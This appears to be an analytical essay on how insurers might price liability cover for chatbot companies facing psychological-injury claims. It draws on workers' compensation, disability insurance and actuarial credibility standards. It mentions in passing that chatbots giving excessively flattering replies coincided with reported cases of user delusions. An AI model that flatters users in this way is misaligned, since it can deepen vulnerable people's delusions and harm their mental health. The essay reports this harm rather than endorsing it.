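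Legal limits on claims make this insurance easier to price. The main federal discrimination law caps distress and punitive damages combined at $50,000 per employee for the smallest employers it covers, rising to $300,000 for those with more than 500 staff. Some states, including California, allow more under their own laws. Employees generally have to complain to an official agency within 180 or 300 days. The insurer can also count the employer's staff, so it knows how many people could sue.

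Therapists' malpractice insurance is even closer to the chatbot cases. It covers claims that a therapist's carelessness led to a patient's suicide or made an illness worse. American policies commonly pay up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year, with a much lower limit for sexual misconduct. But one therapist's bad habit affects perhaps a few dozen patients at a time, while a flaw in a chatbot can affect many users at once.

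### Australian workers' compensation

Australia's experience is probably the most instructive, because its states run large compulsory schemes that pay for psychological injuries at work. Safe Work Australia, the national safety agency, reported in 2024 that the typical serious claim for a mental health condition involved about 34 weeks off work and A$58,600 in compensation, compared with 8 weeks and A$15,700 for serious claims overall.

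The New South Wales treasurer told parliament in 2025 that the number of psychological claims had doubled in six years and that their average cost had risen from A$146,000 to about A$289,000 in five. Together, these increases imply a total cost nearly four times as large. Psychological injuries made up 12% of claims but 38% of costs, so on average each cost about 4.5 times as much as a physical injury. Some of the increase in claims may come from people who would have been ill anyway but are now more willing to claim, which raises an insurer's costs just as more illness would.

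The state measures severity with the Psychiatric Impairment Rating Scale. A specially trained psychiatrist rates the worker from 1 (no real problem) to 5 (totally impaired) in six areas: self-care, social and recreational activities, travel, relationships, concentration, and ability to work. A table converts the median and total of the six ratings into a percentage of impairment. The psychiatrist rates the worker only after the condition has stabilised.

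The companion app user from earlier sections wouldn't qualify, since she has no diagnosis and her app was not part of a job. But she could be rated on the scale if she had developed lasting depression. Ratings of 1 for self-care and travel and 3 for each of the other four categories add up to 14, which gives 13%. If the psychiatrist rated her ability to work at 4 instead, the total would be 15 and the result 15%.

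Under the 2025 rules, a worker needed an impairment score of at least 15% to receive a lump sum for a psychological injury, and more than 20% to receive weekly payments for longer than five years. The state government proposed raising the second threshold to 31%, the lowest score the table gives when the middle rating is 4, or severe. The upper house of parliament resisted the proposal for a long time, and critics there pointed out that few injured workers would reach that score.

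Victoria tightened its workers' compensation scheme in March 2024. Work must now be the predominant cause of a mental injury, and stress or burnout from events that are normal in the job no longer counts. To keep weekly payments after two and a half years, a worker must be unable to work and have an impairment of more than 20%. In 2023, the state had raised the average premium from about 1.27% to 1.8% of an employer's payroll.

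### Limits on disability benefits

Disability insurers don't need to know who caused an illness, which is the hardest question in a chatbot claim. But they still have to verify a mental illness and estimate how long it will last. Many American employers buy policies that replace about 60% of a disabled worker's salary until retirement age, but pay for only 24 months if the disability is due to mental illness. For a 30-year-old earning $60,000 a year, the benefit is $3,000 a month, so the limit caps the total at $72,000. Without it, the insurer could owe about $1.3 million by the time the worker turned 67.

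These policies also have a waiting period, often three or six months. The English office manager, whose depression kept him off work for six months, would get nothing from a policy with a six-month wait. Some policies lift the 24-month limit for schizophrenia or while the person is in hospital, presumably because insurers consider those cases easier to verify.

Insurers can require an independent medical examination, but its independence depends on who chooses and pays the doctor. In 2004 Unum, a large American disability insurer, agreed with state regulators to reopen more than 200,000 claims it had denied or cut off, after complaints about how it had handled them.

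### Which of these controls would suit chatbots?

A policy for a chatbot company could borrow several of these controls. Diagnosis by a psychiatrist whom neither side chose would work well for delusion and mania. A severity threshold would exclude brief distress and, if courts used it too, give the insurer a steadier average. The policy could also exclude grief over a reasonable safety change, the harm most likely to affect every user at once, much as the Australian exclusions cover ordinary workplace events.

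But a liability insurer can't impose these rules on the people who sue its customer. In workers' compensation, the statute that lets someone claim also sets the threshold and the time limit. A chatbot user sues under general law. If a jury awards her $3 million for an injury below 15%, a policy that pays only above that threshold leaves the company to pay the award. Capping the insurer's payments makes the insurer's costs predictable but shifts the uncertainty to the company, or to the claimant if the company goes bankrupt. Only a legislature or the courts could apply the threshold to the claim.

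The Australian rule that work must be the main cause of the injury would be hard to apply to chatbots. In a workplace claim, an employer, a tribunal and a psychiatrist can at least ask what happened at work and when. Deciding whether a chatbot was the main cause would require evidence on what usually happens to similar people who don't use one, and nobody has that evidence for psychosis.

Workers' compensation insurers also have two advantages unrelated to psychiatry. Employers must buy the cover, so the safer ones cannot drop out and leave the insurer with the more dangerous ones. The premium is a percentage of payroll, which employers already have to record for tax. An insurer that charged a chatbot company by hours of use would currently have to rely on the company's own figures.

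## What price would today's evidence support?

Suppose an insurer accepts a chatbot company's count of 1,000,000 adult users and wants to price one harm, new psychotic illness, for one year. It needs to know how many of those users would develop a psychotic illness without the chatbot, how much the chatbot raises that number, how many of the extra cases lead to a paid claim, and what the average claim costs. Researchers have measured only the first of these.

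Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, pooled studies of people aged 18 to 64 and found 266 new cases per million people a year, with a plausible range of 220 to 317. The round figure of 250 used here lies inside that range. Nearly all the data predate modern chatbots, which makes them a good baseline. But results varied widely between places and methods. Population registers gave rates of some psychotic illnesses nearly ten times those from studies that counted people arriving at a clinic. An error in the baseline would change every price below by the same proportion.

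### A low price and a high price

| Input | Low case | High case | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases without the chatbot | 250 | 250 | Measured, in general populations |
| Relative risk | 1.1 | 1.5 | Assumed |
| Extra cases | 25 | 125 | Calculated |
| Share of extra cases that become paid claims | 1% | 20% | Assumed |
| Paid claims | 0.25 | 25 | Calculated |
| Average payment | $100,000 | $3 million | Low figure assumed, high figure borrowed from K.G.M.'s compensatory award |
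| Total payments | $25,000 | $75 million | Calculated |
| Pure premium per user | $0.025 | $75 | Calculated |

The high price is 3,000 times the low one. Causation accounts for a factor of 5 (125 extra cases versus 25), claiming for a factor of 20, and severity for a factor of 30.

The three inputs are unlikely to all sit at the same extreme. If they are independent, and every doubling within each range is equally likely, there is a 90% chance that the pure premium lies between about $0.14 and $14, which is still a 100-fold range. The median is $1.37, but the most expensive outcomes raise the average to about $3.40. An insurer that charged the median would expect to lose money, because it has to collect the average to cover its expected claims.

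### What would narrow the range

A case-control study would do most to reduce the factor of 5, since the existing trials are far too small to detect psychosis. If one healthy person in ten is a heavy user, researchers would need about 900 patients, and as many healthy people, to detect a relative risk of 1.5. About that many new cases occur each year in a population of 3.6 million. Detecting a relative risk of 1.1 would take about 18,500 patients, which is a year's new cases in a population of 74 million.

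The insurer would also have to convert the result into a figure for all users. If heavy users are a tenth of all users and only their risk is raised, a relative risk of 1.5 among them is only 1.05 across the whole million, which is half the extra risk in the low case.

Medical malpractice offers a rough guide to how often injured people file claims. In 1991 Localio and colleagues compared hospital records in New York with malpractice claims and found that only about 1.5% of patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. Chatbot users may be more likely to sue because they have the transcript and law firms are advertising for them as clients.

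The number of lawsuits also counts against the high case. If 90 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users were American adults, the high case would imply about 2,250 paid claims a year in the United States, and the low case about 23. The coordinated California proceeding has only 33 cases, some of them about deaths. People often sue years after an injury, so the count will rise. Even a low final count could mean either that few people were harmed or that few of those harmed sued.

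Severity depends heavily on how many patients recover. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports that users and their relatives had sent to a support group. The median age was 35, and the median duration of symptoms, where reported, was four months. A 35-year-old on $50,000 a year who misses four months of work loses about $17,000 in pay, while one who never works again loses about $1.5 million by 65. About 17% of the reports mentioned a lost job. The reports were voluntary and nobody verified them, so they can't be used to estimate how often these harms occur.

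They also show how hard it would be to decide which claims belong in this calculation. Two clinically experienced raters read each report and agreed poorly on whether it described the start of a new mental illness (kappa 0.35). An insurer covering only new illness would face disputes over this in many of its claims.

If better evidence cut the factors to 1.5 for causation, 2 for claiming and 3 for severity, the high price would be nine times the low one. Disclosing settlements would probably be the easiest way to start, since the companies already know the amounts.

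### If the chatbot has no effect

The insurer could pay less than the low case, but it would still have to pay for legal defence even if chatbots caused no psychosis. Some of the 250 users who became psychotic anyway would have long, strange conversations to show a lawyer.

Suppose that 1% of ill users sue in the low case and 20% in the high case, whether or not the chatbot harmed them. Suppose also that each lawsuit costs $150,000 to defend and that courts award compensation only to users the chatbot harmed.

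| | No effect | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who become psychotic | 250 | 275 | 375 |
| Users who sue | 2.5 | 2.75 | 75 |
| Payments to claimants, per user | $0 | $0.025 | $75 |
| Legal costs, per user | $0.38 | $0.41 | $11.25 |
| Total per user | $0.38 | $0.44 | $86.25 |

In the low case, legal costs are about 16 times as large as compensation. Including them narrows the gap between the low and high cases from 3,000-fold to about 200-fold, because most of the people who sue would have been ill anyway.

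Courts will sometimes compensate people the product didn't harm. If one in ten of the groundless claimants in the no-effect column won $3 million, the cost per user would rise from $0.38 to about $1.13. An insurer could need to charge more than $1 per user even if the product had never caused psychosis.

### How many claims an actuary wants

Actuaries conventionally require 1,082 claims before they trust an observed claim frequency completely. *Credibility* (Mahler and Dean, 2001), a textbook chapter for trainee actuaries, explains this standard.

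If claims arrive independently, a claim count that averages n has a standard deviation of √n, which is 1/√n of the average. Ninety per cent of counts fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average. To be 90% sure that the observed claim frequency is within 5% of the true one, an actuary needs 1.645 ÷ √n = 0.05, so n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims. The 90% and 5% are matters of judgment, and an actuary who chose 95% and 7.5% instead would need 683.

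A pure premium also depends on the size of each claim. The standard then becomes

claims needed = 1,082 × (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of claim sizes divided by their average. With a CV of 3, the actuary needs 10,820 claims. A CV of 3 is a reasonable guess for chatbots. The invented mix of social media claims, in which half the claimants receive nothing and 5% receive $3 million, has a CV of 3.3, which puts the standard at about 12,900.

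In the high case, with 25 paid claims per million users a year, 10,820 claims would take 433 million user-years, or about half a year of ChatGPT's worldwide use. In the low case, the same number of claims would take 43 billion user-years, or 48 years of ChatGPT use at its present size. An actuary could therefore learn fairly quickly that the risk was high, but would need decades to confirm that it was low.

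When there are too few claims, actuaries blend what they have with other information:

estimate = Z × observed figure + (1 − Z) × other information

Z is the square root of the ratio of the number of claims to the number needed. For the 33 California cases, Z = √(33 ÷ 10,820), or about 5.5%. If those cases pointed to a cost of $40 per user and the insurer's previous estimate was $2, the blended estimate would be 0.055 × $40 + 0.945 × $2 = $4.09. A weight of 5.5% is generous, since the cases include deaths and have no payments attached. The remaining weight goes to other information, which for a car insurer is last year's rate, based on many thousands of claims, but for a chatbot insurer is the range from $0.025 to $75.

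Wider collections of AI cases don't help much to price psychological harm. *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reported that generative AI had produced more than 700 American lawsuits by the end of 2025. It classed about a tenth as personal injury, but tied those to privacy violations and misused data. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reported on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, in which the harms were mostly the two named in the title.

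The 1,082 standard also assumes that customers are alike and their claims independent. *A Note on Full Credibility for Estimating Claim Frequency* (1972) points out that real customers differ, which makes the estimate less precise than the standard implies. Accumulation risk reduces precision more. In the earlier example of a chatbot with one bad year in five, the yearly average has a standard deviation of half its mean. The insurer would then need about 1,082 × 0.5² ≈ 270 years of data to meet the same standard, however many users it has.

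### Pricing before the data exist

Insurers have always sold some cover without 1,082 claims, usually by first borrowing a price from a similar line. If a therapist pays $400 a year for malpractice insurance and gives 1,200 hours of therapy to 80 patients, the insurance works out to $5 per patient or 33 cents per hour. At that hourly rate, the price would be $10 a year for someone who chats for 30 hours and $500 for our companion app user, who chats for perhaps 1,500. The borrowed price therefore depends mostly on whether an hour with a chatbot is as risky as an hour with a therapist, whose patients come because they are already unwell. The Actuarial Standards Board (2014), which sets professional rules for American actuaries, expects borrowed experience to resemble the new risk in frequency, severity or similar characteristics, and it is hard to argue that therapists' malpractice experience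 does.

Insurers currently fill most of the gap in evidence with expert judgment. CSIS quotes a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, whose answers mostly reflected "views and opinions rather than data". Joerg Proeve, an adviser to insurers, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that most technology insurers still price AI companies by revenue, headcount, sector and past claims. By those measures, a companion app and a payroll tool with the same revenue pose roughly the same risk.

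Specialist insurers look at the AI itself. Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, and AIUC tests a system with thousands of simulated attacks before insuring it. Testudo relies on litigation data and can give a quote within an hour from facts such as whose model the customer uses and for what, according to S&P Global. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports that all three entered the market in 2025 or 2026, so none has more than about twenty months of claims to learn from.

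Proeve says he has seen no public demonstration that a measurable feature of an AI system predicts how often losses occur and how much they cost. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to link the two for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a customer's behalf. For chatbots, the obvious feature to test is the rate of flagged replies, but nobody has tied that rate to claims. Without such evidence, insurers may add a margin for uncertainty, which raises the price for careful companies too, as the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*.

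Customers are reluctant to share internal data because they fear that insurers will use it against them in a dispute. Proeve adds that insurers have a reason not to look for weaknesses, since they may be sued if they find one and do nothing. Questionnaires can be unreliable. Cyber insurers used to ask whether applicants required a second proof of identity at login, and by Proeve's account half of those who said yes had not set it up properly. A company's assurance that its companion app detects suicidal users deserves the same suspicion.

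Scenarios let an insurer estimate how much it could lose without knowing how likely the loss is. Suppose a faulty update doubles the rate of new psychosis for one month among an app's million users. That would add about 21 cases, which would cost $12.5 million using the high case's figures for claiming and payment. An insurer covering 40 such apps built on the same model would owe $500 million, or $200 million if each policy had a $5 million limit. Adding a $1 million sublimit (a lower cap) for mental injury claims to each policy would reduce that to $40 million.

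Cyber insurance started with low limits in the late 1990s, and CSIS notes that the market took about 20 years to mature, with large data breaches between 2013 and 2017 supplying much of the loss data. Mahler and Dean point out that limits on individual claims also speed up learning, because they make claim sizes less variable. With a cap of $250,000 per claim, the invented mix above would have a CV of about 1.1, and the number of claims needed would fall from 12,900 to about 2,500.

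Timing matters too, because a person may become ill in 2027 and sue in 2030. Under an ordinary liability policy, the 2027 insurer pays, having set its price three years before the lawsuit. A claims-made policy covers claims made during the policy year, so the 2030 insurer pays, having seen three more years of verdicts. The customer bears the risk that nobody will renew the policy once the lawsuits start. Testudo sells this kind of cover to companies that use generative AI, and Risk & Insurance reports that it is meant to include bodily injury claims.

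Insurers usually start with little cover and expand it as data improve, but this may fail for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that AI agents change so fast that actuarial models will always lag behind them. Chatbots can also change overnight. Most of the 86 dated reports to Morrin and colleagues described harm that began in the second and third quarters of 2025, around the time of the OpenAI update that made its chatbot excessively flattering, though the number of users was also growing. If an insurer treated each new model as a new risk, a version used for six months in an app with a million users would produce only 12 or 13 paid claims even in the high case, enough for a Z of about 3%. An insurer could instead require notice of each major change, test the new version and adjust the premium during the year.

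### A defensible price and a guess with a cap

A hypothetical companion app with a million adult users pays $1 million a year for insurance that covers up to $5 million, including legal costs. In the low case, claims and legal costs total about $440,000, and the insurer keeps the rest of the premium. In the high case, they total $86 million. The insurer pays $5 million, losing $4 million after the premium, and the company must pay the other $81 million.

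The insurer can sell this policy without knowing which case is true. If it pays either nothing or the full limit each year, it breaks even before expenses when it pays the limit one year in five. The insurer is guessing, but the limit keeps its worst loss affordable. The $1 million is almost no evidence of how dangerous the app is.

An insurer can defend a price when it can show where each input came from and which new findings would change it, and when any loss data borrowed from other risks resemble the risk being priced. Physical injury from harmful advice comes closer to meeting this standard than psychosis does. Malpractice insurers know what a delayed diagnosis or a wrong dose usually costs, though they don't know how often chatbot users act on bad advice. For new psychosis, the baseline rate is the only input that would meet the standard.

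Customers can find out what a quote is based on by asking what would lower it. A company that halved its chatbot's rate of flattering replies would want a cheaper policy, but an insurer that prices by revenue and headcount would have no reason to offer one.
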